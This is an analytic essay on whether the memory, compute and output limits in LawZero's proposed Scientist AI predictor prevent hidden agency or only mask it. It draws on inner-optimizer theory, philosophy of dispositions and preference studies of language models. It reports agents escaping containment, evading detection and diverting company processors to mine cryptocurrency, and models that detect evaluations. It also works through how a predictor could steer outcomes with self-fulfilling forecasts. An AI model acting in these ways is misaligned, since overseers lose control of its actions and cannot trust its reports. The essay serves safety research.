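# Whether Architectural Constraints Remove Hidden Agency or Only Limit Its Expression

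## The predictor, its constraints and the worry about what forms inside it

Scientist AI is a proposed design for an AI system that estimates how probable statements are and pursues no goals in the world. It comes from LawZero, a Montréal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The name refers to an idealised scientist who wants to understand the world rather than change it. Bengio's group hopes to use the system as a research tool and as a check on more dangerous AI systems. The full system does not exist yet. LawZero (2026) described it as "being developed" in September 2026, when Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to the work.

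The design responds to a worry about AI agents, systems that plan and act by themselves to complete a task. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes recent agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated toward goals that nobody had specified. His remedy is to separate predicting from wanting. Earlier work on oracles, machines that only answer questions, mostly assumed a fully formed superintelligence and asked how to contain it. Bengio's group wants to train the system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all. This aim goes further than containment because it concerns what the system becomes as well as where its outputs go.

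### From theories to a trained network

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divided the system into two parts. The first is a world model, which proposes theories: causal explanations of the observed data, written as statements that a person can read. The world model does not settle on one favourite. It weights each theory T by how well T accounts for the data D, multiplied by a prior that halves with every extra bit needed to write T down:

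P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−length of T in bits)

The other part answers questions. Ideally, the probability of an answer Y to a question X would be an average of what all the theories predict, each counted according to its weight:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D), summed over every theory T

Nobody can compute that sum for any interesting question. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a wet lawn. It is easy to estimate the probability of wet grass given rain, but estimating the probability of rain given wet grass requires weighing every other way the grass could have become wet. These include snow, sleet, their combinations, and causes not mentioned in the question, such as a neighbour's sprinkler. The number of alternatives grows exponentially with the number of unstated variables.

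The developers get around this with amortized inference. They train a neural network in advance to produce approximately the number that the full calculation would have given, so it doesn't have to work through the alternatives for each question. Most of the computation then happens during training, and each answer afterwards takes little time. The training examples can come largely from the world model itself, which can generate as many imagined cases as computing resources allow. The 2025 paper compares this with Go. The rules fit on one page of code, but a network that plays well has to be large because it has to approximate a calculation that nobody can carry out exactly.

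The theories are short and legible, but the network that turns them into answers (the inference network) is large and opaque. Bengio and colleagues accept that its quick answers will generally remain uninterpretable unless someone asks the system for increasingly detailed explanations. If something unwanted formed during training, it would most easily go unnoticed in this network.

### One query through the 2026 version

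Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, keep the inference network at the centre and specify more of what surrounds it. Causal theories now enter mainly through the definition of the probability that the network must match. The training data also changes, with a preparation step that rewrites most source material as records that somebody said something. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward becomes a record that the Society made this claim in 2025, and the claim itself becomes a hypothesis whose probability the network has to estimate. This is meant to make the network treat text that expresses goals as evidence to explain, whereas an ordinary language model would learn to continue it. So far the paper gives requirements for this step but no finished algorithm.

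Suppose a researcher asks for the probability that a compound damages the liver, given the results of three animal studies. The query has two parts, the statement and its context. The inference network can reply at once with a number between 0 and 1, say 0.12. Bengio and colleagues liken this to fast, intuitive thinking, which can be incoherent and fail on unfamiliar questions.

For a more careful answer, the system uses the Explainer, a second learned component that proposes intermediate statements relevant to the query. Here it might propose that the compound blocks a particular enzyme, or that one laboratory used a contaminated batch. The Explainer only chooses which statements to consider, and the inference network estimates how probable each one is. The system draws several sets of statements, averages the answers they lead to, and arrives at, say, 0.2. It can give the researcher the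 statements along with the number, as a record of the reasoning. When the context contains somebody's claim, the Explainer must include a statement that the claim is true, so that the network has to judge whether it is true and not just whether someone made it.

The number then passes to the Scaffold, ordinary code that calls the inference network and determines how its answers are used. Releasing a prediction can change the thing predicted, as when a published price forecast moves a market. The Scaffold therefore looks for a number that the network would still give after taking the release into account. There may be several such numbers, or none, and the Scaffold must choose by explicit criteria that an auditor can check.

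The last component is the Guardrail. It uses the inference network to estimate the probability of a harmful event, which human designers have specified beforehand, both if the system releases its answer and if it withholds it. It compares the two probabilities on a log-odds scale, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by a set threshold or more, the system returns a symbol meaning "no prediction" instead of the numerical answer. For example, if the estimated probability of harm is 1 in 10,000 when the system withholds the answer and 3 in 10,000 when it releases it, the log-odds increase by about 1.1. A threshold of 1 would therefore block the answer, while a threshold of 2 would allow it.

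In the deployment that the 2026 paper analyses, the same network produces both the answer and the harm estimate that determines whether the system releases it. If the network understated harm on certain queries, the system would release harmful answers that it should block. Bengio and colleagues recognise this, and they devote most of their safety argument to arguing that training is unlikely to produce such a network, because it would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many queries.

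### The three pillars of agency

The 2025 paper explains why a system of this kind should be safer than an agent, using an account of agency that builds on ideas from the AI researchers David Krueger and Max Tegmark. On this account, agency rests on three pillars, each of which comes in degrees.

Intelligence is knowledge and the ability to learn and reason. Affordances are the actions and channels through which a system can affect the world; a person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but have none. Goal-directedness means favouring some outcomes in the world over others and producing outputs that bring them about. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. According to Bengio and colleagues, a classifier that learns only to match the frequencies in its data is not goal-directed, but it becomes goal-directed if someone artificially gives one category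 twice the weight of another.

The 2025 paper claims that an AI system needs all three pillars (intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness) to pose the dangers it describes, and that removing any one would avoid most kinds of loss-of-control risk. *The Scientist AI*, the non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the plan as limiting affordances and goal-directedness while pursuing intelligence. The 2025 paper constrains two pillars for redundancy, although it holds that constraining one would be enough.

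The claim is plausible, but it is an argument, not an experimental result, and it depends on the qualifier "most". Constraining affordances is also very different from constraining goal-directedness. Affordances are largely visible from outside, so an engineer can list a system's channels and close some of them. Some affordances remain even then, because people read a predictor's answers and act on them, as the 2025 paper concedes. Goal-directedness can't be listed in this way. A designer can choose not to write a goal into the system and can avoid training methods that reward one, but whether the resulting network favours some outcomes over others depends on what training has produced in its weights.

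### Objectives that training can produce

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of how a network might acquire an objective of its own. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the search for a good shape.

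Training a neural network is itself a search, in which a learning algorithm adjusts the weights until the network scores well on the base objective, which the developers choose. The trained network usually works without searching for anything, like the bottle cap. But the best way to score well can be to run a search, in which case the trained network is an optimizer too. Hubinger and colleagues call this a mesa-optimizer, though "inner optimizer" is now the more common name. Its objective, the mesa-objective, is whatever training found that produced good scores, rather than something a programmer wrote.

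The two objectives can favour the same behaviour throughout training and different behaviour later. In the 2019 paper's example, developers reward a system for reaching the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. The system may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and it will score the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, a system that learned to seek red things will competently navigate to the furniture. The paper also draws a looser analogy to human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but people care about many other things, and some choose not to have children. Once training ends, the network's outputs depend on the objective it learned and no longer on the one its developers used.

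The term "inner optimizer" describes the kind of algorithm a whole network runs, not a small agent inside it. Whether a network is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so behaviour alone does not settle the question. Hubinger and colleagues thought that learned optimization could in principle arise in any sufficiently expressive system, not only in systems that learn from rewards, but they added that the conditions for it were very poorly understood.

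LawZero uses a broader term, implicit agency, which its *Goals Without Authors* defines as agent-like behaviour that emerges from an AI system without anyone having designed it to be there. The 2026 paper adds that a system's stated outputs may not reveal it. Hidden agency means the same thing here. Its opposite is explicit agency, where a developer wraps a model in a loop that prompts it to keep acting until the task is done. A Scaffold can supply explicit agency, so a system built around the inference network may be an agent even if the network is not. LawZero's examples of hidden agency include an incident that researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported in December 2025, in which one of their agents had opened a connection to an outside address and diverted company processors to mining cryptocurrency.

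Hidden agency and inner optimizers overlap but are not the same. A network might behave as if it had goals because it learned habits from goal-directed human writing, even if it does no internal search. A network might also search internally for a good proof without having any objective beyond that calculation. People worry about a network that both behaves as if it had goals and searches internally for ways to achieve an objective in the outside world.

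LawZero traces hidden agency in today's language models to two stages of training: learning to imitate human text, which is full of people pursuing goals, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting results. Scientist AI drops both. Its developers also do not intend to start from an existing language model, and they require training that never rewards the network for what happens after people use its answers. Bengio and colleagues remain concerned that an inner optimizer could form in the network's weights and give generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They argue only that such a network would be extremely rare among those that training might produce.

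### Three limits on the network

Some of the further protection, then, would have to come from limits on the inference network itself. Statelessness means that the network's output depends only on the current query, because no writable memory lasts from one query to the next. A compute bound limits the size of the network, its training or the computation it may use on one query. An output restriction limits the form of the answer, here to a single probability. The 2025 paper on Scientist AI does not propose a ceiling on compute, and it predicts that more computing power will bring the network closer to the correct probabilities. Its argument still relies on limited compute, since a network short of computation could plan secretly only by making worse predictions elsewhere.

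None of these limits directly restricts the network's objective. A network could have no memory, a modest computational budget and only a number as output, and its weights could still encode a preference about which number to give. The limits may also shape what training produces, so that a goal the network has no way to advance never forms. In that case they would prevent hidden agency rather than hide it. But that needs a separate argument for each limit, because restricting what a network can do does not by itself restrict which goals it develops.

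## What it means to remove, prevent or mask agency

Training a network under these limits can have three results. The network may form no goal. It may form a goal that has no effect on its answers, so that each one is what an unbiased predictor of equal skill would have given. Or it may form a goal that has a weak effect, shifting some answers as far as the limits allow. A limit prevents hidden agency if it makes a goal unlikely to form. It masks hidden agency if a goal forms but the limit blocks or weakens its effect. Removing agency would mean changing a network that already has a goal so that it no longer has one. A limit placed on a finished network can't do that, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

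Two imaginary chess networks each take a position and return the probability that White will win. Neither keeps memory between positions, and both have the same fixed amount of computation. The pattern network bases its estimate on features it recognises, such as an exposed king or an extra rook. The search network works through possible moves and replies internally, judges the resulting positions, and bases its estimate on those judgments. Both might return 0.7 for the same position, and it is impossible to tell from that number alone which network produced it, or whether a preference for White raised it from 0.65.

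The timing of a limit also matters. If engineers train a network freely and afterwards allow it to output only a number, the limit can mask a goal but comes too late to prevent one from forming in training. A limit that holds throughout training might prevent a goal or only mask it. Scientist AI is an example of this more hopeful case, because its inference network would train under its limits from the start.

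### The packed glass

Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar problem with dispositions, which are tendencies such as fragility that a thing can have without ever showing them. The obvious analysis is that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out problem cases for this analysis, including one described by Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material seems disposed to break when struck, but it wouldn't break, because the packing would absorb the blow. Johnston calls the packing a mask, and Bird calls it an antidote.

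C. B. Martin's counterexample is the "electro-fink", a device attached to a live wire that cuts the power whenever a conductor touches the wire. A fink removes the disposition at the moment of testing, whereas a mask leaves it in place and blocks its effect.

If a network has a goal, restricting its output to a number is like packing a glass, which protects it but leaves it fragile. Prevention is closer to an example in David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), in which glass-blowers anneal a new joint to make the glass itself less fragile. Lewis also imagines a sorcerer who does nothing to his favourite glass but watches it, ready to cast a spell that makes it unbreakable the instant something strikes it. A monitoring system that retrained a network as soon as it began to misbehave would work the same way, and until then the network would be as dangerous as an unmonitored copy.

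Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen deny that the packed glass is fragile in the relevant sense. They hold that it is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. But on Lewis's principle, two things that are exact internal duplicates and obey the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, so the sorcerer's glass is as fragile as any other from the same production line. Lewis did not apply this principle consistently. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, his own treatment of masks leans towards Choi and Gundersen's answer.

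The dispute matters less to a safety engineer than it might seem, because both sides agree about what happens once the constraints are removed. This is a practical concern with neural networks, since anyone who copies the weights has the same network without the constraints, and so does a developer who reuses it in a product with memory and tools. Masking protects people only in deployments that keep the constraints.

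Philosophers of action make a related distinction between ability and opportunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) uses the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She keeps her general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability to serve right now. Taking away a network's memory or its channels to the world removes opportunities in the same way. But the tennis player learned to serve with a racquet, while a network trained under these limits from the beginning has never practised pursuing anything across several queries. Many philosophers hold that skills require practice, which is a reason to hope that limits during training prevent some kinds of agency. This reason is not conclusive, because a good predictor of human behaviour has to learn a great deal about how people pursue goals, and some of that knowledge might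 transfer.

### Where agency sits

Whether closing a channel removes agency also depends on what kind of thing can have agency. One tradition judges this by behaviour. On Daniel Dennett's account, it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to a system if doing so helps to predict what it will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. On a strict version of this view, closing a system's channels removes its agency by definition. A chess network whose output nobody reads, for example, has almost no agency, because it produces no behaviour that a goal would help to predict.

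Other researchers look for agency in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Hubinger's account of inner optimizers is an example. If agency lies in what the weights compute, closing a channel leaves it intact.

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues go beyond their claim about loss-of-control risk and say that removing any one of the three pillars of agency would eliminate agency altogether. That is close to being true by definition, because they call an entity agentic only if it has all three. The claim therefore depends on treating agency as a property of the whole system. An entity that is not an agent by this definition can still have preferences, as the person with locked-in syndrome does. If somebody gave her a device that followed her eye movements, she could act on her preferences immediately, without acquiring any new goals.

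Removing affordances only masks agency, even if the definition makes it sound like removal. Removing goal-directedness would change the mechanism itself, as prevention requires. But the claim that agency is gone would then be only as strong as the evidence that training produced no goal.

The 2026 paper aims to prevent agency, but its theorem is about harm. Bengio and colleagues count a network as dangerous only if deploying it behind the Guardrail would make a specified harmful event too likely. A network with a silent goal is not dangerous by this definition, and neither is one whose harmful answers the Guardrail reliably blocks. They say their argument applies whether bad answers come from an inner optimizer or from ordinary approximation error. This is a reasonable basis for a safety case, since people are mainly concerned about harm. But even if every assumption holds, the theorem does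 not limit the probability that a goal forms.

Critics of the 2025 paper have challenged its contrast between a goal-directed chess program and a neutral classifier. If somebody trains a classifier to sort chess moves by quality and then plays whichever move it rates highest, they reply, the classifier becomes a chess player without any change to its weights. In their view, the decision to treat its outputs as moves made it an agent.

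The critics are right about the system as a whole. A few lines of code would turn the pattern network into a player: list the legal moves, ask for White's probability of winning after each one, and play the move with the highest number. The builders of Scientist AI intend agency to enter in much this way. In the version that *AI Safety* (2026) describes, the scaffold receives the goal, develops a plan and proposes actions. But the preference for White is in the code, where anyone can read and change it. If a programmer replaces "highest" with "lowest", the same network will play for Black. A network with a hidden preference for White could return numbers that led Black into bad moves, and changing the code would not change that preference.

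### Searching for an estimate and searching for an outcome

The search network is a harder case. It comes close to meeting Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, because it searches through moves for those that score well. However, it searches for both players, looking for White's best move and then Black's best reply, in order to produce an accurate estimate that favours neither.

A network searching for ways to achieve a goal in the world would instead choose its output for the effect it would have. Suppose White's coach reads the network's estimate before deciding whether to accept a draw. An honest estimate of 0.4 would persuade the coach to accept. A network with the goal of a White victory would predict this and report 0.7 so that the game continues.

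A network can also favour White without searching for anything. Suppose the developers of the pattern network mistakenly gave White's wins twice the weight of other results in training. If p is the true probability that White wins, the network would score best by reporting

q = 2p / (1 + p)

The network would report about 0.57 when the true probability is 0.4. It is goal-directed by the 2025 paper's standard, but it would report 0.57 whether or not a coach was listening. Ordinary calibration checks can find this bias by comparing the network's numbers with the results of many games. But a network that adjusts its number to the coach could be accurate in every game where accuracy doesn't harm its goal.

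Search over the effects of the network's own answers can improve accuracy and influence the world at the same time. Suppose both players see the network's probability that White will win before the game continues. If the network reports 0.5, Black plays on calmly and White wins half of such games. If it reports 0.95, Black becomes discouraged and White wins 95 per cent of them. Both answers are calibrated, so calibration doesn't determine which one to give. But the average error, on the usual logarithmic measure, is about 0.69 for the first answer and 0.20 for the second. A network that chose the answer with the lowest expected error would therefore report 0.95 and make White much more likely to win, even if it had no preference about who wins. In the 2026 design, the Scaffold makes this choice so that it doesn't happen inside the weights.

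Some alignment researchers make a related distinction between inner induction and inner optimization. Inner induction is a learned procedure that draws conclusions from the information in a query. For example, a chess network might infer from the first twenty moves that Black is a beginner and adjust its estimate. The kind of inner optimizer that worries people selects outputs for what they will bring about. Experiments have already found look-ahead inside trained networks, but on this view that doesn't show that the networks have goals, because planning ahead can be part of making a prediction.

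This distinction is useful but not sharp. A predictor with limited time has to choose which possibilities to examine, and even defenders of the distinction accept that good reasoning under a time limit involves something like agency. Others think of induction as a restricted form of optimization. In the chess example, the important difference is what the choices affect. The search network affects only its own calculation when it decides to examine a rook sacrifice before a quiet pawn move, but it affects the game if it chooses between 0.4 and 0.7 according to what the coach will do.

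### Loosening a limit without retraining

If a limit only masks a goal, removing the limit should reveal the goal. In the constraint-lifting test, an experimenter loosens one limit while keeping the network's weights fixed, then checks whether its answers start to favour some outcome. The experimenter might let the network write a note that becomes part of its next query, use more computation, or answer in sentences. The weights have to stay fixed because further training could create the goal that the test is meant to detect.

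A positive result can still mislead, because the test may create the ability it was meant to detect. Suppose the experimenter lifts the restriction on output by attaching the code that turns numbers into moves. Both chess networks will immediately start trying to win, including a pattern network with no preference of any kind. Lewis describes a similar case, a thing that isn't disposed to break but would become fragile as soon as something struck it. Philosophers also discuss a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but makes a distinctive noise when struck, which causes a man who hates styrofoam to rush over and tear it apart. A passer-by who saw only the blow and the broken dish would wrongly conclude that the dish was fragile.

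Lewis adds a subtler case, in which a glass is fragile because of one property, but striking it removes that property and gives it another that makes it fragile in a different way. The glass breaks, but this reveals nothing about why it was fragile before. Similarly, a network might have a hidden goal while the goal-directed behaviour that an experimenter observes comes entirely from the new note-taking loop. An experimenter who inferred the hidden goal from that behaviour would be right that the network had one but would misidentify it.

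A better test would loosen a limit without supplying an objective, and ask a question whose correct answer doesn't depend on how people respond to it. For example, the experimenter could ask the network for White's chance of winning today's game and say that the coach will use the number to choose tomorrow's player, Anna if it is above 0.5 and Boris otherwise. A second version would reverse the rule. Today's result doesn't depend on the rule, so a predictor that only estimates the result will give the same number both times. If the number moves from one side of 0.5 to the other, so that Anna plays in both cases, the network's answer depends on who will be chosen tomorrow.

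One such shift could be noise, so the experimenter would have to repeat the test. Bengio and colleagues suggest a standard for judging the results. They write that intention is hard to establish but can be recognised statistically, because it reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behaviour would be extremely unlikely to reach. If each shift were equally likely to favour Anna or Boris, the probability of twenty shifts in a row towards Anna would be about one in a million.

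Negative results are harder to interpret. A finkish disposition in Lewis's sense disappears as soon as someone tests for it, and a network might change its answers when a query resembles a test. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues cite work which found that current AI models can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. An experiment might also miss a goal that affects only endgames by testing only openings, or miss one that depends on memory and extra computation together by loosening one limit at a time. Some dispositions also take time to have an effect. Lewis points out that interrupting a process that works by accumulation, such as the growth of tiny cracks, prevents its result. Similarly, a goal that needs hundreds of queries to advance will not show up in ten.

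Loosening a limit can also put the network in conditions so unfamiliar that it performs badly at everything. A network that has never received its own notes in a query may not use them. Its poor performance would then look the same as the absence of a goal.

### What behaviour under the limits can prove

Bellot and colleagues have proved that, for an important class of cases, observers can't learn enough by watching a network while its limits are in place. This matters because lifting a limit is so error-prone. They consider an AI system that uses an internal model of the world to choose actions to maximise a measurable result. The observer sees the situations, the choices and the results, and wants to know what the system would choose after something in the environment changes.

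Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. It has learned their exact success rates, which are 40 per cent for A and 60 per cent for B. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree on everything the observer has seen, including how often each treatment goes with healthy blood pressure. Under one model, A succeeds in 20 per cent of the new patients and B in 80 per cent. Under the other, A succeeds in 80 per cent and B in 40 per cent. A system with the first model would choose B and a system with the second would choose A, but no record of past behaviour could show which model a system had.

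The paper also gives an exact condition for when an observer can rule out a choice. In this simple case, the observer can rule out treatment A only if

P(healthy blood pressure and success, given B) + P(healthy blood pressure and failure, given A) − 1 > 0

where the probabilities come from the period of observation. In the example the left side is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so A remains possible. The corresponding figure for ruling out B is −0.8. Both probabilities in the formula count only cases in which the new condition had already occurred by itself, so the observer can rule something out only if that condition was common during observation.

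If the condition almost never occurred, the result is close to −1, the same as with no data at all. Lifting a limit that was in force on every query during training and testing creates a condition that never occurred in the earlier record. However long that record is, it can't by itself rule out any choice the network might then make. This extends the theorem to a case that Bellot and colleagues don't discuss, but it follows from the same formula.

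The theorem assumes that the system is competent, that it maximises something, and that the observer can measure what it maximises. Someone looking for hidden agency would have a harder task, because they would not know what the goal was or whether there was one. The theorem applies only to evidence from behaviour. It doesn't rule out learning about a goal by examining the weights, or arguing from the training process that such a goal is unlikely to form. A claim that a limit has prevented agency will have to rest on one of those kinds of evidence.

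## Statelessness: goals without memory between queries

Of the three limits on the inference network, statelessness has the most direct argument that it prevents hidden agency. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues point out that a goal involves an arbitrary choice. A chess program could try to lose as competently as it could try to win, and the idea of pursuing a goal doesn't determine which it should do. They infer that a goal-directed system needs a persistent state to keep track of its choice and continue pursuing the same goal. If they are right, a network that starts afresh with every query has nowhere to store a goal.

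The 2026 paper defines the network as a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every query in a fixed collection. Each query has a maximum length, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a network reads. The network may carry information forward while it reads a query, but because it is stateless, it must discard that information before the next one. The 2025 paper adds that two identical queries should receive the same result. If the Explainer takes part, its random proposals could make the answer vary slightly from call to call, but earlier queries would still not affect it.

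These definitions rule out memory that the network can write to, but not the weights, which persist between queries and shape every answer. A goal needs something that stores which outcome to pursue, and it may also need a record of progress towards that outcome. Weights can store the outcome but can't record progress, because they don't change after training.

A simple thermostat can keep a room near 20 degrees without a record of past temperatures. A dial holds the target, and a sensor measures the current temperature. Similarly, the pattern network and the few lines of code that turned it into a chess player would try to win for White throughout a game without remembering any moves. The 2025 argument correctly assumes that a goal needs a persistent state, but the weights can provide it. The 2026 paper claims only that statelessness is an additional protection against strategies that need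 a persistent state across queries.

### Preferences that survive a new session

Large language models offer some evidence on whether weights alone can hold a stable preference, because a model that answers each question in a new session has no record of its other answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They told each model to reply only "A" or "B". They sampled the answers independently and swapped the order of the options, so that a habit of choosing the first one would not look like a preference.

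The researchers then tested whether a single ranking could explain each model's choices. Their statistical model gives every outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and it predicts that a language model will choose x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is one unit ahead of y and both spreads are 1, the probability is about 0.76. This formula fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent.

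Mazeika and colleagues also found that a simple linear formula could estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. Since no answers carried over between sessions, the consistency must have come from the weights.

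Other researchers dispute how to interpret this consistency. The paper reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison between countries with two rating scales. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but consistently valued lives equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models and allowed them to answer that they had no preference or that it depended. When asked directly about their preferences, the models gave these neutral answers in 48.2 to 100 per cent of responses, depending on the model.

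These objections weaken the claim that the models have strong values, but they matter less to the question about memory. An indifferent model that broke ties at random would produce many cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. If its forced choices instead form an orderly ranking, it is breaking ties by some rule stored in its weights. The inference network in the 2026 design must also answer every query, because only the Scaffold can withhold a prediction. When several answers are equally accurate, a tie-breaking rule would be enough to favour one outcome.

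A more serious objection is that a stable ranking may influence only the answers to questions about it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings for seven newer models, and these rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, the sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

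Entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, with a confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6 per cent. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Telling the models to try hard improved the results in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the judges could recognise better work. The models did worse when winning would fund a harmful cause, with those entries winning only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against entries whose prompts named no cause. This shows that a consequence described in a single query can change what a model without memory produces, although Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

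The evidence suggests that weights can hold a stable ranking, but it gives little reason to think such a ranking usually becomes a goal. It also comes from language models trained by imitation and, in most cases, human feedback, methods Scientist AI would not use.

### Steering a counter with accurate forecasts

Decision theory gives a precise account of when a system can pursue a goal without memory. In a Markov decision process, the world is in some state s, the system chooses an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. If future rewards count for less by a factor γ below 1 at each step, the best total that the system can expect from state s satisfies

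V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

In a Markov decision process, the value of an action depends only on the current state and the action itself, not on how the world reached that state. A system that sees the whole state can therefore act optimally without memory. If it sees only part of the state, memory can help, because earlier observations may contain information that the current one lacks.

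Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper describes a counter that illustrates what a memoryless predictor could do if its queries contained the whole state. The counter stands at a whole number and moves up or down by one at each step. Before each move, the network receives the current position and forecasts the probability of an upward move. The counter then moves up with a probability equal to the released forecast, except that forecasts below 1/4 count as 1/4 and forecasts above 3/4 count as 3/4. (The paper's printed formula has an inequality reversed, but its text requires this reading.) Any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 is therefore self-fulfilling.

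Suppose the network's weights encode a preference for the number 50. It forecasts a 3/4 chance that the counter will go up when the counter is below 50, 1/4 when it is above, and 1/2 when it is at 50. Every forecast is correct. But if the counter starts at 0, it rises by half a step per move on average and reaches 50 after about 100 moves.

It then stays nearby. In the long run, the counter must cross between any two neighbouring positions equally often in both directions. If it spends a share π₀ of its time at 50 and a share π₁ at 51, then

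π₀ × 1/2 = π₁ × 3/4, so π₁ = (2/3) π₀

Beyond the positions next to 50, each position has a third of the share of the one before it, because the counter moves outward a quarter of the time and back three quarters of the time. The positions below 50 have the same shares as those above it. The shares add up to 3π₀, where π₀ is the share at 50, and they must total 1, so the counter is at 50 for 1/3 of the time. It is one step away for 4/9 of the time and two steps away for 4/27, so it is within two steps of the target for 25/27 of the time, or about 93 per cent.

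A predictor that always forecasts 1/2 would be just as accurate, but the counter would wander. Even if it started at 50, it would have only about a 2.4 per cent chance of being within two steps of 50 after 10,000 moves.

The steering network fits the 2025 paper's description of goal-directedness, since it favours one outcome over others that are otherwise equal. It does this with three rules, no memory and no internal search. Bengio and colleagues use the counter to illustrate a symmetry condition that would exclude this kind of steering towards any target except zero. The example shows that statelessness does not rule out such steering, though it doesn't show that training would produce such a network.

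### Plans that need a record

The result changes if the query doesn't give the counter's position. A memoryless network must then make the same forecast every time, so it can't hold the counter in place, and the counter either wanders or drifts steadily away.

Suppose instead that each query gives only the direction of the previous move. A memoryless network can slow the wandering most by forecasting a reversal, with 1/4 after an upward move and 3/4 after a downward one. After 10,000 moves this reduces the typical distance from the starting point from about 100 to about 58, but the counter still doesn't settle near any target. In this version, statelessness does prevent the network from holding the counter near 50, because a network with memory that knew the starting position could add up the moves, work out where the counter was, and again keep it within two steps of 50 for 25/27 of the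 time.

Most queries to a predictor network wouldn't include its earlier answers or what people did with them. A query about a compound's effect on the liver, for example, might contain the results of three animal studies and nothing about the network's past. With only that information, the network couldn't wait for its tenth approval before giving a harmful answer, or abandon a plan because an auditor had become suspicious the day before.

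Memory would also help a network understate harm consistently across queries, but some coordination is possible without it. A rule in the weights could make the network rate every product from one manufacturer as safer than it is. The network would give the same false answer to the same query each time, so it wouldn't need to remember its earlier answers. But such a rule can't adapt to anything outside the query. With enough cases, people could also discover it by comparing the forecasts with the manufacturer's actual safety record, though the harm might already have occurred by then.

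### How state returns

How much statelessness protects people therefore depends on what enters the queries. The easiest way to bring memory back is to include earlier answers in the context. According to the 2025 paper, anyone who fed the system's outputs and new observations into its next query could turn it into an agent. This could also happen by accident. A researcher with a follow-up question might paste in the previous answer, and a Scaffold that helps with a long project might add a summary of the work so far.

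The 2026 format easily allows this, because a query's context is a logical combination of statements, and some of those statements could be a log of earlier answers. The maximum query length limits how much history the network can receive, but Bengio and colleagues give no figure for it in their definition. A few hundred tokens would fit a handful of previous answers, while hundreds of thousands would fit a detailed record.

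The 2025 paper also considers a hidden agent that tries to reconstruct a persistent state from clues in the text of the query. The paper recommends leaving any reference to the AI system out of the query. Where that is impossible, the query can state that the system is disconnected from the world. The 2026 design makes both precautions harder to apply because the Scaffold and the Guardrail have to ask the network about the effects of releasing its own answer. These queries reveal that the network is part of a deployed system, and stating that the answer has no effect would defeat their purpose.

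The world can also serve as the memory. In the original counter example, the counter's position records the progress so far. The network reads that position from the query and need not represent that its own forecasts helped to put the counter there. The same could happen with a real forecast. If the network understates the risk of a compound, a company may sell more of it, and a query about the compound a year later will describe a larger market, even if the context includes none of the network's past answers.

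Finally, answers can reach later versions of the network through training data. Bengio and colleagues' proposal allows developers to include observations made after deployment in a larger dataset for a later training run. For example, a log might record that the predictor gave a compound a 12 per cent chance of causing liver damage in 2028, and a hospital report might record what happened to the patients. The next network could learn from both. It would not inherit a goal from the old weights unless developers started training from them, so this channel is slower and less direct than a long context. Bengio and colleagues add that the current training run would not reward a network for manipulating future data, because that run's dataset is fixed.

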